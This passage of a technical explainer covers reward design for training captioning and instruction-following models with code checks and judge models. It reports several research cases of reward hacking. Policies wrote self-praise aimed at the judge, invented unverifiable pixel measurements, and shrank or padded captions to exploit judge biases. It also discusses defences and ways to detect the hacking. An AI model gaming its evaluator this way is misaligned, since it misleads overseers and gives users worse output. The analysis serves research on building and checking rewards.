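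Combining code and the judge worked slightly better than using either alone. The FollowBench score was 73.6 without the judge, 73.8 without the code and 75.3 with both. But when Viswanathan and colleagues started from a model without any instruction training, leaving out the code raised the score from 51.7 to 55.3, so the value of combining them depends on the starting model. Scoring the responses took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end processors. Using five samples per question instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

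### When the code and the judge disagree

*Vero* mixes the two scores for the whole response, using the data from *MM-IFEngine*:

accuracy reward = 0.5 × code score + 0.5 × judge score

The code score is the share of constraints met, and the judge's score from 1 to 10 is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The judge scores below for the four café captions are invented and assume that the judge has a reference describing the café.

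| Caption | Code score | Judge's score | Accuracy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh coffee and a great team | 1 | 8 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| Sunrise over the beach | 1 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Sunrise sunrise sunrise | 1 | 2 | 0.56 | −0.28 |
| Good morning, our doors are open | 0 | 7 | 0.33 | −1.39 |

The blended score ranks the good caption first more clearly than either score does alone. Code gives three captions the same reward, and the judge scores the good caption only one point above the "Good morning" caption. But the update makes the false beach caption slightly more likely, and the "Good morning" caption ranks below the repeated-word caption.

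Whether that last ranking is right depends on why the user asked for "sunrise". If it is the name of a campaign, a caption without it is useless, but if it was just an idea, almost anyone would prefer the friendly caption. To rank the friendly caption above the one that repeats the word, the developer would have to give the code's score less than about 36 percent of the weight, which would be wrong for the user with the campaign.

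The bonus from Pyatkin and colleagues is even stricter. If meeting both conditions is worth 1 and the reward model gives high scores only to the well-written captions, the coffee and beach captions earn 2, the repeated-word caption earns 0.5 and the "Good morning" caption earns 0. The reward model receives only text, so it can't penalize the beach.

The judge prompt in *Vero* also mentions the user's explicit constraints. If a required word is missing and the judge detects it, the judge will lower its score for a failure the code has already counted. A developer who wants the code and the judge to measure different things could tell the judge to ignore length and keywords.

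### What each reward checks

The next table covers these methods and the earlier caption methods. Every entry that involves a judge or reader depends on that model being right.

| Reward | Checks in an instruction | Leaves unchecked | Checks in a caption | Leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | One stored answer | Every other good answer | Identical wording | Whether other captions are true |
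| Code checks, as in IF-RLVR | Length, keywords, format | Tone, relevance, quality | Form only, unless the text or position is known | Hallucinations and omissions |
| Holistic judge with a text reference | Tone, relevance and overall compliance, roughly | Exact counts | Agreement with the reference | Details that the reference lacks |
| Rubric with a text-only judge | Each listed criterion | Anything the list omits | Facts in the rubric | False claims that no criterion covers |
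| Code and judge averaged | Countable conditions by code, the rest by the judge | Whether one failure should outweigh the other score | Form, and agreement with any reference | Details that the reference lacks |
| Questions that a reader answers from the text | Whether the response contains the requested facts | Tone, length, keywords | Support for the stored answers | Claims that nobody asks about, and style |
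| Claim-by-claim judge with the photo | Truth of statements about the photo | Tone, length, keywords | Hallucinations, and omissions if it has a list of facts | Details that the judge can't see, and style |

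## How trained models exploit the reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes many thousands of captions, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge overrates some feature even slightly, that feature can become common in the policy's captions. The same bias would matter little if a developer used the judge once to compare two captions.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

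judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers features such as length, flattery and a response's claims about its own quality. By the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias in the policy's responses grows during training. Noise isn't tied to any particular feature, so the policy can't learn to increase the noise.

GRPO cancels a bias in the judge's scores only if it favours every caption equally. Suppose the judge gives one of four equally good captions an extra point for ending with "This description is complete." The update then reinforces that sentence as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct answer among four attempts at a mathematics problem.

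### Captions that praise themselves

In early runs of *Vero*, some responses began to include text addressed to the judge instead of the user. One had a claim to document "every distinguishable visual element" in the image. Another ended with a statement that it satisfied all requirements, and a third included an explanation for leaving out the box that short answers need. Sarch and colleagues note that such statements give the user no information.

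The text-only judge in *Vero* cannot detect anything that both the caption and the reference leave out. It therefore has difficulty refuting a claim that the caption is complete, and judges are supposed to reward completeness and accuracy.

Policies can still exploit a judge that sees the image. One of the baselines in *RubiCap* used a 7-billion-parameter vision-language judge that received the image, the caption and a reference, and returned a number from 0 to 10. The two smaller policies learned to praise their own captions instead of describing the image. On most test images, they wrote only sentences such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." The table shows how often each model's captions beat those of its untrained version after training on PixMoCap images.

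| Policy size (parameters) | Holistic judge, no reference | Holistic judge, with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| 3 billion | 64.0% | 7.8% |
| 2 billion | 57.2% | 9.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter model also got worse at tasks other than captioning. Its average on nine general benchmarks fell from 77.6 to 47.3, and its score on one of them, a set of science questions, fell from 80.5 to 24.7.

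Huang and colleagues blame holistic scoring, which they compare to a "vibe check". That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge without a reference also scored holistically and caused no such collapse. The prompts may explain the difference. The version with a reference asks the judge to compare two captions, so the judge might mistake "this image description is absolutely correct" for a verdict on the reference. Chance may also play a part, since a policy has to produce such a sentence before an update can reinforce it.

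The smaller policies collapsed and the largest did not, which is also odd, since one might expect a more capable model to be better at finding a judge's weaknesses. Perhaps the smaller models' honest captions contained more errors and earned lower scores, so switching to praise raised their scores more.

### Invented measurements

The early *Vero* policy also made up precise details. When it described screenshots, it reported a vertical gap of 15 pixels between two input fields, a circle about 16 pixels across, exact colour codes for both ends of a gradient, and font sizes. Sarch and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably determine such details from a screenshot.

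Invented pixel distances are a more extreme version of the bakery awning problem. A caption that invents a green awning conflicts with a reference that mentions a red one. But references almost never give distances in pixels, so the judge has nothing to check an invented distance against, and the distance looks like careful work.

A judge that sees the image might do no better, because it would have to measure the gap itself. The outcome then depends on how the judge treats claims it can neither confirm nor reject. Two prompts for evaluating finished captions treat these claims differently. The main diagnostic test of *ClaimDiff-RL* doesn't count a claim as a hallucination if it can't be settled from the image, while the prompt that Huang and colleagues used to rank captions counts a plausible claim that the judge can't verify as a mild hallucination.

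If a developer used the first rule in a reward, the policy would lose no reward for inventing measurements. The second rule would discourage invented measurements, but it would also discourage reasonable remarks, such as that a photo was probably taken at dusk.

### Captions that shrink

Xing and colleagues trained two versions of their 3-billion-parameter captioner using judges as the reward, to compare with their question-based reward. For one, they used UnifiedReward, a reward model that also has 3 billion parameters. This version's captions became steadily shorter until it wrote only ":description".

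Xing and colleagues trace this to the reward model's training data, which included many captions from text-to-image datasets. Those captions tend to be short and cover only the main objects. A short caption therefore resembled what the model had learned to score highly, even though the task was now to describe everything in the image.

The table shows how well a text-only reader could answer questions from the captions. The average covers 11 benchmarks, including the four shown.

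| Reward | Charts (ChartQA) | Infographics | General images (SEED) | Mathematics (WeMath) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 65.6 | 40.2 | 64.1 | 54.4 | 39.9 |
| UnifiedReward | 54.9 | 33.6 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 71.4 | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.3 | 42.5 |
| Questions, as in *CapRL* | 80.5 | 64.8 | 70.6 | 60.1 | 48.3 |

An average of 38.4 is surprisingly high for a model that writes one word. The scores probably come from a checkpoint before the final collapse, since a reader given only ":description" could not answer more than half of a set of chart questions.

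Captions also shrank under a much stronger judge. The holistic baselines in *ClaimDiff-RL* used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, with instructions to penalize hallucinations more than omissions, to penalize hedging when the image is clear, and not to reward length by itself. The training reward rose quickly while the captions became much shorter, especially when the judge had no reference.

Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the judge deducts 2 points for a false claim and 1 point for an omission, and the policy has a probability q of being right about an important detail. Stating the detail loses 2 × (1 − q) points on average, and omitting it loses 1 point, so stating it gives a higher expected reward only if q is above 0.5. If the judge notices only half of all omissions, omitting the detail loses 0.5 points on average, and q has to be above 0.75. If it notices one omission in ten, q has to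 be above 0.95.

A judge without a reference will overlook more omissions, which fits the steeper fall in length. The policy made fewer false claims, in line with the judge's instructions, but the captions got worse overall even as the reward rose.

### Captions that grow

For the other version, Xing and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge. It had the opposite bias, toward long captions, and the policy learned to add passages unrelated to the image.

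The average of 42.5 is still better than the untrained model's 39.9. The longer captions presumably contained more facts as well as more padding, and a reader looking for one answer can skip the padding. The captions would be less useful to a person who wanted a description of the picture.

When Xing and colleagues used two 3-billion-parameter vision-language judges to train the same policy, one judge made the policy's captions longer and the other made them shorter. This supports the claim that a developer can't guess the direction of a judge's bias. They also conclude that vision-language judges are fundamentally unreliable as rewards, but two judges of that size are weak evidence for such a broad claim. In *RubiCap*, the 7-billion-parameter judge without a reference improved captions in five of six training runs.

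### How policies exploit structured rewards

Policies have also exploited rewards based on questions, claims or code checks, which don't depend on a general impression. Huang and colleagues found that the released *CapRL* model often ends captions with a statement that the description should give a text-only model enough information to answer any question about the image. This closely resembles the self-praise in *Vero*, although no judge gave the *CapRL* policy an overall score.

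The sentence's assurance that the caption is sufficient may make the reader guess instead of answering that the information is missing. A guess would be right about a quarter of the time. The blue frisbee caption left one of four questions unanswered, so a guess on that question would raise the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.56. Alternatively, the sentence may have no effect on the reward and repeat an instruction in the policy's prompt.

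In other cases, policies exploited gaps in what the reward measured. They invented details that no question covered, wrote excessively long captions, left out text that appeared in the images when only correctness was scored, and repeated required keywords without solving the user's problem.

With a holistic judge, the policy learns to produce features that the judge overrates, and the developer may not identify those features until they fill the captions. Gaps in a structured reward are easier to anticipate, because a developer can read the questions or criteria and look for what is missing. They are also easier to repair. For example, Tang and colleagues added a check on the caption's claims, and Xing and colleagues added a length penalty.

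In *ClaimDiff-RL*, claim-based rewards rose more gradually than holistic ones, and the captions stayed longer. But performance also deteriorated with further training, so the paper uses the step-200 checkpoint for every reward. Policies may still repeat safe details or adapt to the style of the judge's prompt, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Defences and where they stop working

Sarch and colleagues told the judge to give any response that praises itself the lowest score, 1, however good the rest of it is. Suppose seven of eight captions score 7, and the eighth would score 8 but praises itself. The eighth caption's total reward is 0.2, compared with 0.73 for the others, and its advantage is −2.65 instead of the +2.65 it would have had without the rule.

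They report that strict instructions were enough to fix the problem. But the rule only works if some captions in a group contain no self-praise. If all eight contain it, they all get a 1 and the policy learns nothing from that group, so a developer should introduce the rule before self-praise becomes widespread.

The rule also covers only comments on the caption's quality, so a model can still invent details such as a pixel size, which a text-only judge can't check. Removing self-praise also doesn't make a reward informative. Huang and colleagues tested fixed criteria that included a ban on self-evaluation, and these criteria improved the captions only a little.

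*ClaimDiff-RL* uses code to discourage hedging. A program counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", allows one for every 90 words, and multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with each extra one:

reward × e^(−0.1 × number of phrases above the allowance)

A 200-word caption may contain two hedging phrases without penalty, but one with five loses 26 percent of its reward. The penalty cut hedging from 1.75 to 0.89 phrases per 100 words, below the allowance of 1.1. The judge's prompt already described hedging as an error when the image is clear, but that instruction had not been enough.

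Less hedging didn't make the captions much more accurate. Average hallucinations per caption fell from 1.60 to 1.52, and omissions rose from 0.76 to 0.80. The program also recognizes only the phrases on its list, a limitation stated in the paper.

The right length penalty depends on whether the judge favours long or short captions. A penalty on long captions would have helped with the judge that favoured padding, but it would have sped up the collapse under UnifiedReward. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by setting upper and lower limits on caption length relative to the reference. These limits prevent extreme lengths, but the policy can still replace useful sentences with useless ones while staying within them.

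*ClaimDiff-RL* closes a different loophole by giving empty comparisons a neutral reward. Otherwise, a caption that contains almost no claims could earn the full reward.

The evidence that a stronger judge helps is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro is far more capable than the judges Xing and colleagues tested, but it still led to shorter, less complete captions when it gave a single score. In *RubiCap*, a judge about ten times as large made almost no difference. A stronger judge should make fewer factual mistakes, but it can't correct a reward that gives the wrong weight to omissions.

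Rubrics can also go out of date, like the one under which the caption with the black dog earned full marks. A developer could instead write each rubric during training, based on the policy's current captions, but Huang and colleagues expect that to cost far more and delay every training step.

Their own figures suggest the delay is the greater obstacle. Of the $628 they spent on 50,000 images, $517 went to captions from GPT-5 and Gemini, which a developer could reuse, and only $111 went to writing the rubrics. Training goes through the images once, so each image needs one rubric whether a model writes it early or late.

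New rubrics could let earlier mistakes return. Once the policy reliably mentions the frisbee, a rubric that lists only current mistakes will no longer include it, and nothing will stop the policy from leaving it out again. Keeping some of the older criteria would prevent this, though the judge would have more to check.

### Whether the gains survive a different judge

The reward can rise during training because the captions improve, because the policy gets better at exploiting the judge, or both. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) states that the score from the training rubric is guaranteed to rise and by itself is not evidence of improvement. Developers therefore need a second measurement that the policy didn't train on.

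*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to measure reward hacking. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses to prompts unlike those in training. For example, the training judge's average score might rise from 0.60 to 0.90 while the stronger judge's rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. The gap between them has then widened from 0.10 to 0.35, which is a warning sign of reward hacking. A constant gap would not be, because one judge may simply grade more generously.

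The paper also tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. This helps a developer find criteria that the policy has learned to satisfy only in appearance. But if both judges overrate long responses, their scores will rise together as responses get longer, and the developer won't be able to detect this bias by comparing them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three strong models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which marks a criterion as met only if all three agree. The training judge and the panel apply the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference between their scores comes from the judging, not the criteria. The paper also includes experiments with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models to confirm that exploitation of the judge persists at other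 sizes.

The panel is strict because all three models must agree. If each model independently recognized 90 percent of the criteria that a response meets, all three would recognize only 73 percent of them. Some gap would exist even without reward hacking, so here too its growth is more informative than its size.

Because the panel uses the same rubrics as the training judge, this method can detect a policy that fools the judge but not one that exploits a gap in the rubric. If no criterion covers the dog's colour, the caption with the black dog gets full marks from the training judge and all three panel members.

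The *Expert-Guided Rubrics* paper trains a system that retrieves documents and writes answers, and leaves the training rubric out of the second measurement. Two judges from different model families see the question and a correct answer, and rate the system's answers from 1 to 10. Their scores rank the training methods in the same order as the retrieval results do, so the gain from the rubric persists. This is encouraging, although checking an answer against a known correct one is easier than judging a caption.

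*RubiCap* has the most thorough checks for captions. GPT-5.4 ranked its 7-billion-parameter model first among five anonymous sources of captions. Huang and colleagues repeated the ranking with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the model came first each time. Claude's ranking is the most independent confirmation, because GPT-5 was one of the models whose captions shaped the training rubrics.

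They also used two metrics that don't depend on a judge. CAPTURE extracts objects, attributes and relations from a caption and compares them with those in a reference. SPECS, which is based on CLIP, measures how well a long caption fits the image. The table shows the results for training on PixMoCap with rubrics.

| Policy size (parameters) | Win rate against the untrained model | CAPTURE, before and after | SPECS, before and after |
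|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 70.8% | 57.6 → 59.4 | 69.4 → 75.5 |
| 3 billion | 68.6% | 56.9 → 57.9 | 68.8 → 69.5 |
| 2 billion | 61.6% | 57.3 → 57.2 | 67.3 → 64.4 |

The largest model improved on all three metrics. GPT-4.1 preferred the smallest model's new captions in 61.6 percent of comparisons, but the model's scores on the other two metrics did not rise. Those two metrics are imperfect, and CAPTURE gives no credit for true details that the reference lacks. Even so, the smallest model's gain is much less certain than its win rate suggests.

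A more practical test is to train new vision-language models on the captions. Huang and colleagues did this after recaptioning about 3.5 million images. Models trained on captions from the 3-billion-parameter RubiCap models averaged 43.0 on nine benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for a model trained on GPT-4V's captions. The difference is small, but captions full of self-praise would be unlikely to produce it.

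The gains from *CapRL* depend on how its captions are judged. A text-only reader answered far more questions correctly from its captions than from the untrained model's. When GPT-4.1 compared the two models' captions directly, *CapRL* won 59.4 percent of the time on PixMoCap images but only 45.4 percent on DenseFusion images. GPT-4.1 was told to ignore length and writing style, so a bias against long lists shouldn't explain the mixed result. The model learned to include more answers in its captions, but this didn't consistently make them better descriptions.

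In the human study by Huang and colleagues, expert annotators saw an image and two anonymous captions and picked the better one. They chose the 7-billion-parameter RubiCap model's caption in 70 percent of the comparisons that included it. The other captions came from the untrained model, two larger models and the dataset's human annotators. None came from a model trained on a judge's single holistic score, so the study can't show whether people would prefer the rubric-trained model to that kind of model.

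## How accurate a judge must be, and who checks the results

A judge that makes random mistakes can still train a policy well, because random mistakes average out over thousands of rollouts, unlike mistakes that favour a particular kind of caption. Studies that disagree about how accurate a judge must be have often looked at different kinds of mistake.

If the judge that gave the rewards also scores the final test, its consistent preferences can raise both the reward and the test score, so the developer can't tell how much the model has actually improved.

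### When wrong verdicts average out

Suppose a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts and gets each one wrong with probability e, whatever the response looks like. If a response truly meets a share r of the criteria, it earns correct passes at a rate of r(1 − e) and mistaken passes at a rate of (1 − r)e. The expected reward is the sum of the two:

expected reward = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + (1 − 2e)r

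While the judge's error rate e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so a better response still gets a higher reward on average. If one caption meets 8 of 10 criteria, another meets 4, and the judge gets 20 percent of verdicts wrong, the captions' expected rewards are 0.68 and 0.44, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24. At 50 percent, both captions have an expected reward of 0.5, and above 50 percent, the worse caption has the higher expected reward.

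These are averages, and the judge can still misrank a particular pair. With 20 percent of verdicts wrong, the better of these two captions scores higher 86 percent of the time, ties 9 percent of the time, and scores lower 5 percent of the time. With a single criterion that only the better caption meets, the better caption scores higher 64 percent of the time. Using more criteria therefore makes the same judge's rewards steadier, provided its errors are independent.

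The two kinds of error can occur at different rates. If the judge wrongly passes a share f of unmet criteria and wrongly fails a share m of met ones, the factor becomes 1 − f − m. A lenient judge that passes 40 percent of unmet criteria and fails 5 percent of met ones still ranks captions correctly on average.

Now suppose the judge also gives a steady bonus b for length or tone. A worse caption with the bonus beats a better one without it, on average, if

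b > (1 − 2e) × (difference in r)

Random errors that do little harm alone make a small bias more powerful. If one caption meets 6 of 10 criteria and another meets 5, an otherwise perfect judge would reverse their order only if its bias added more than 0.10 to the second caption's score. If 20 percent of the judge's verdicts are randomly wrong, a bonus above 0.06 is enough, and if 40 percent are wrong, so is a bonus above 0.02.

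### Cheap judges in medicine, law and finance

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters in practice. The tasks were free-form answers to medical, legal and financial questions, each with its own rubric. The study did not include captions. Its judges only had to read text, but judging a caption may also require seeing what it describes.

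Fifty-two models first graded the same medical answers, and their agreement with Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 51 to 96 percent. Twelve of them then served as judges for training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. Three frontier models that had given no rewards (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) graded the trained models' answers.

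The table shows some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, the medical benchmark.

| Training judge | Agreement with the frontier models | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 84% | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 0.11 |
| Mistral 4 small | 66% | 0.38 |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 0.34 |
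| None (untrained) | – | 0.33 |

As a judge, Gemma 4 26B did almost as well as Grok 4.20 at about a tenth of the price. Grading 1,000 answers cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, which used the more careful procedure of the final evaluation. Across all three fields, Gemma produced 95 percent of the improvement that the best judge did.

However, Plesner and colleagues singled out this judge after seeing the final training results. Before training, a developer could instead pick the cheapest judge with at least 80 percent agreement. That rule delivered 82 percent of the possible improvement overall, but only 46 percent on the HealthBench test in the table.

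The bottom of the table fits the formula. As a judge, LFM2 24B agreed with the frontier models about as often as expected by chance, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained with it barely changed. But with the same judge, the smallest model's score fell from 0.29 to 0.03 as its answers shrank to about one token, so a judge with no useful signal can still make a model worse.

Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models nearly as often as Gemma 4 26B did, yet using it as the judge ruined the policy. Plesner and colleagues don't determine the cause. Its errors may have consistently favoured some kind of answer. It also failed to return a verdict on 8 percent of the criteria in the first test, which may have mattered.

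Without this judge, agreement accounts for about two thirds of the variation in scores associated with the choice of judge. In the runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, with this judge included, no measure tested accounts for more than about a tenth. A judge's consistency when grading the same answer twice predicted these scores particularly poorly, since a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

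The claim in the paper's title holds for a well-chosen cheap judge, and some cheap judges are also accurate. Gemma 4 31B agreed with the frontier models on 86 percent of criteria, while pairs of frontier models agreed with each other on 84 to 91 percent. But the study had no controlled repeats, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

It also had no dedicated test for reward hacking. In the legal and financial runs, the average answer length grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 4,900, just under the limit, which by the end cut off between 35 and 96 percent of answers. Plesner and colleagues can't say whether the extra text was useful. If the frontier models also overrate long answers, their grades wouldn't reveal the problem.

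### Why other studies find that the judge matters more

In an earlier experiment, Plesner and two co-authors randomly flipped the results of tests that checked computer code. Flipping up to 20 percent of the results lowered the score by only about one point. The formula predicts this because it assumes that errors are random flips.

A Qwen mathematics model improved even when its rewards were purely random. Plesner and colleagues cite two follow-ups, including *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, that attribute the improvement to contaminated data and to a side effect of the rule that limits how far one update can go. Learning from random rewards is therefore poor evidence that a bad judge is good enough.

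They also cite a comparison of training judges with and without step-by-step reasoning, in which the trained policies learned to exploit the judges' biases. Xing and colleagues tested two caption judges that had the same problem, one rewarding brevity and the other rewarding padding.

How capable a judge must be also depends on what it has to decide. A larger judge made almost no difference in *RubiCap*, where each criterion already contained the relevant fact. Deciding from the photo whether a 200-word caption deserves a 7 or an 8 is much harder, and results from rubric-based text tasks may not apply to it.

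### How often caption judges are right

For *ClaimDiff-RL*, three experts checked about 300 verdicts by Gemini 3 Pro on hallucinations and omissions in roughly 100 captions, and found 87 percent correct. If the errors were random, the factor 1 − 2e would be 0.74, so differences between captions would shrink to about three quarters of their size.

With 300 verdicts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 83 to 91 percent. In the audit, the experts checked only the errors that Gemini reported, so the 87 percent doesn't measure how many hallucinations Gemini missed.

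A second judge, GPT-5.2, examined captions of the same 160 images from three models: the one before reinforcement learning and the two trained with claim-based rewards. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two judges rank the captions by number of errors. A value of 1 means the same ranking, and 0 means no relation.

| Captions | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
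| All three models | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Relative reward | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Own-errors reward | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| All three models, judges without a reference | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The judges agree less on omissions, probably because they must also agree on which facts are important enough to mention. Averages over 160 images can still be reliable when agreement on single captions is weak, but only if the disagreements are random.

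*ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the lower agreement after training to subtler errors. Fewer errors also leave less variation for the judges to agree on. But the policy may have learned to avoid the errors that Gemini detects while still making some that only GPT-5.2 detects. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

Gemini flagged fewer hallucinations and omissions when it had no reference. It flagged at least one hallucination in 77 of 160 captions without the reference, compared with 111 with it. The missing reference may not be the only cause, because the two prompts differ in other ways. For example, the prompt without a reference tells the judge to ignore missing background details, which would lower the omission count by itself.

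### Judging one criterion at a time

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can judge separate qualities of the same response. Nine doctoral students compared pairs of responses on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, factual accuracy or clarity. Three students judged each pair. The open-ended part of the benchmark has 299 prompts, including requests for image captions.

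In 69 percent of these prompts, at least two criteria favour different responses. For example, one caption may be more complete while the other contains fewer false claims.

The table shows how often some of the 25 models agreed with the students on the open-ended prompts. Random guessing would be right half the time in the first two columns and about 10 percent of the time in the last.

| Judge | Average over criteria | Factual accuracy | Every criterion right |
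|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 65.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 75.7% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7% | 70.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.8% | 58.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4% | 48.2% | 9.4% |

The last column looks worse than it is because each prompt has about 3.3 criteria. A judge with an independent 70 percent chance of getting each criterion right would get them all right only about 30 percent of the time.

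The pairs are also unusually hard, because Xiong and colleagues discarded those on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality. The judges would do better on ordinary pairs, and models released since 2025 would probably do better too. But GRPO compares several captions from one policy, and these can be as hard to tell apart as the benchmark pairs.

The judges mostly repeated the same errors from run to run. A majority vote over repeated runs raised the share of cases in which o4-mini got every criterion right only from 32.8 to 37.1 percent. If its errors were independent between runs, a majority vote over five runs would cut a 30 percent error rate to 16 percent, and o4-mini would get every criterion right more than half the time. Most of its errors must therefore recur, so they wouldn't average out in training either.

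Even four models trained specifically as judges averaged only 46 to 56 percent. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to training on overall preferences, which doesn't teach a model to separate the criteria.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model in the bottom row, was also the holistic judge in the *RubiCap* baselines. It did no better than chance at picking the more factually accurate response, yet training with it as the judge, without a reference, improved captions in five of six runs. Either ordinary rollouts are easier to tell apart than the responses in the accuracy test, or much of the improvement was in qualities other than accuracy.

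### Who wrote the references, gave the rewards and judged the tests

The next table shows which models filled each role in four of the methods.

| Method | Wrote the references, questions or rubrics | Gave the reward for captions | Judged the main caption test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vero* | The source datasets supplied references | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| CapRL, from Xing and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the questions | Qwen2.5-3B answered them | A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B answered benchmark questions |
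| RubiCap, from Huang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote rubrics, using five models' captions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, with human-written captions as references |

In *Vero*, the overlap casts more doubt on the gains than on the losses. The policies trained only on checkable answers received no scores from Qwen3-32B during training, so its scoring can't have shaped their answers. Their measured collapse on conversation and instruction following is therefore fairly trustworthy. The fully trained model's improvement is less certain, except on the conditions that code checks.

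CapRL's main test uses nearly the same reader as its reward. But the test questions come from public benchmarks, not from the model that wrote the training questions, so the policy can't have benefited from that model's habits.

Gemini 3 Pro had a fourth role in *ClaimDiff-RL*, writing captions for the two million images the policy trained on before reinforcement learning. Anything it consistently misses could affect every stage.

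This overlap doesn't easily explain why claim-based rewards beat holistic ones, since Gemini gave both kinds of reward. But the test may favour the claim-based method, because both list differences from a reference and check them against the image.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 only partly addresses the concern. It leaves out the models trained with holistic scores, and the paper reports correlations instead of GPT-5.2's average error counts, so readers can't tell whether a second judge would rank the rewards in the same order.

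### Other judges and human readers

RubiCap separates training from testing most clearly, because GPT-4.1 judged its captions on CapArena but gave none of the training rewards. Huang and colleagues chose CapArena because, to their knowledge, it matches human preferences more closely than any other automatic caption metric.

A win rate from an imperfect judge follows the same formula as the reward. Suppose people would prefer the trained model's captions 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 reverses their choice in a random 20 percent of comparisons. The reported win rate would be 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 62 percent. Random errors make a real gain look smaller, but the judge could also exaggerate the gain if it consistently favors some style.

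The number of images also limits what a win rate can show. With 500 test images, chance can move a rate near 50 percent by about four points in either direction. RubiCap's 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 70.8 percent against its untrained version on PixMoCap images, far outside that range. But the 2-billion-parameter model's win rates against CapRL's larger model were 54.0 and 51.4 percent, which is close to a tie.

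Judges from other model families also favoured the 7-billion-parameter model, and it had the highest Elo rating (a chess-style ranking based on wins and losses) in a study with expert annotators. The human result matters most here because people don't share a language model's particular biases.

The agreement among automatic judges is less independent than it looks if they all follow the same scoring rule. In the blind ranking, GPT-5.4 rated each caption from 0 to 10 on four qualities and combined them:

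total = (accuracy + completeness + clarity) / 3 − 1.5 × hallucination penalty

A caption that scores 8 on each of the first three criteria and has a hallucination penalty of 2 gets 5 overall. A less complete and less polished caption with three 6s and no penalty gets 6. Replacing the judge tests whether GPT-5.4 applied the rule fairly, but not whether the rule should penalize hallucinations so heavily. Someone who cares more about coverage could rank the captions differently.

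### Tests with known answers

CaptionQA avoids this choice of weights because its score is the share of questions that a text-only model answers correctly from the caption. With captions limited to 100 words, RubiCap's 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.0 points higher than the same model before RubiCap training. With limits of up to 300 words, it also beat a 32-billion-parameter model. RubiCap never trained on questions of this kind, so the gain is good evidence that its captions contain more useful information for their length.

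CapRL did train on such questions, but the pretraining results described earlier are better evidence for it. Two of the three new models in that experiment used Qwen components, which might have suited captions from a Qwen policy. But the third combined InternLM with a CLIP image encoder, and its gain over DenseFusion was about as large as the others'.

Recaptioning the same images helped with ShareGPT4V as well as DenseFusion. When Xing and colleagues replaced the ShareGPT4V captions, the smallest new model's average rose from 56.7 to 58.7.

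RubiCap's pretraining results are similar, though the gains are smaller. The new model scored higher on eight of nine benchmarks when pretrained on captions from the 3-billion-parameter model trained on PixMoCap than when pretrained on GPT-4V's captions. (The paper reports an average score of 41.8 for GPT-4V's captions, but the nine scores it lists average 41.3, so the average gain may be slightly larger than reported.) The largest improvement was on MM-Vet, from 16.9 to 21.4, while the score on MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, fell by about a point.

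*ClaimDiff-RL* reports a similar check on five benchmarks of questions about images. Most of the gain on them only recovered what the model had lost when it was trained to imitate captions. When the developers skipped the imitation stage and trained the original Qwen model with the own-errors reward, its average rose only from 66.9 to 67.5. This suggests that claim-based training does little harm to general vision, but it is weak evidence about whether the captions became more accurate.

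A developer could easily check *Vero*'s results independently by having a model from another family rescore the responses to the judged benchmarks, with no further training. Plesner and colleagues report prices at which 1,000 text-only verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $11. Verdicts on captions would cost more if the judge also received the photos, but it could then check details that Qwen3-32B could not check without them.
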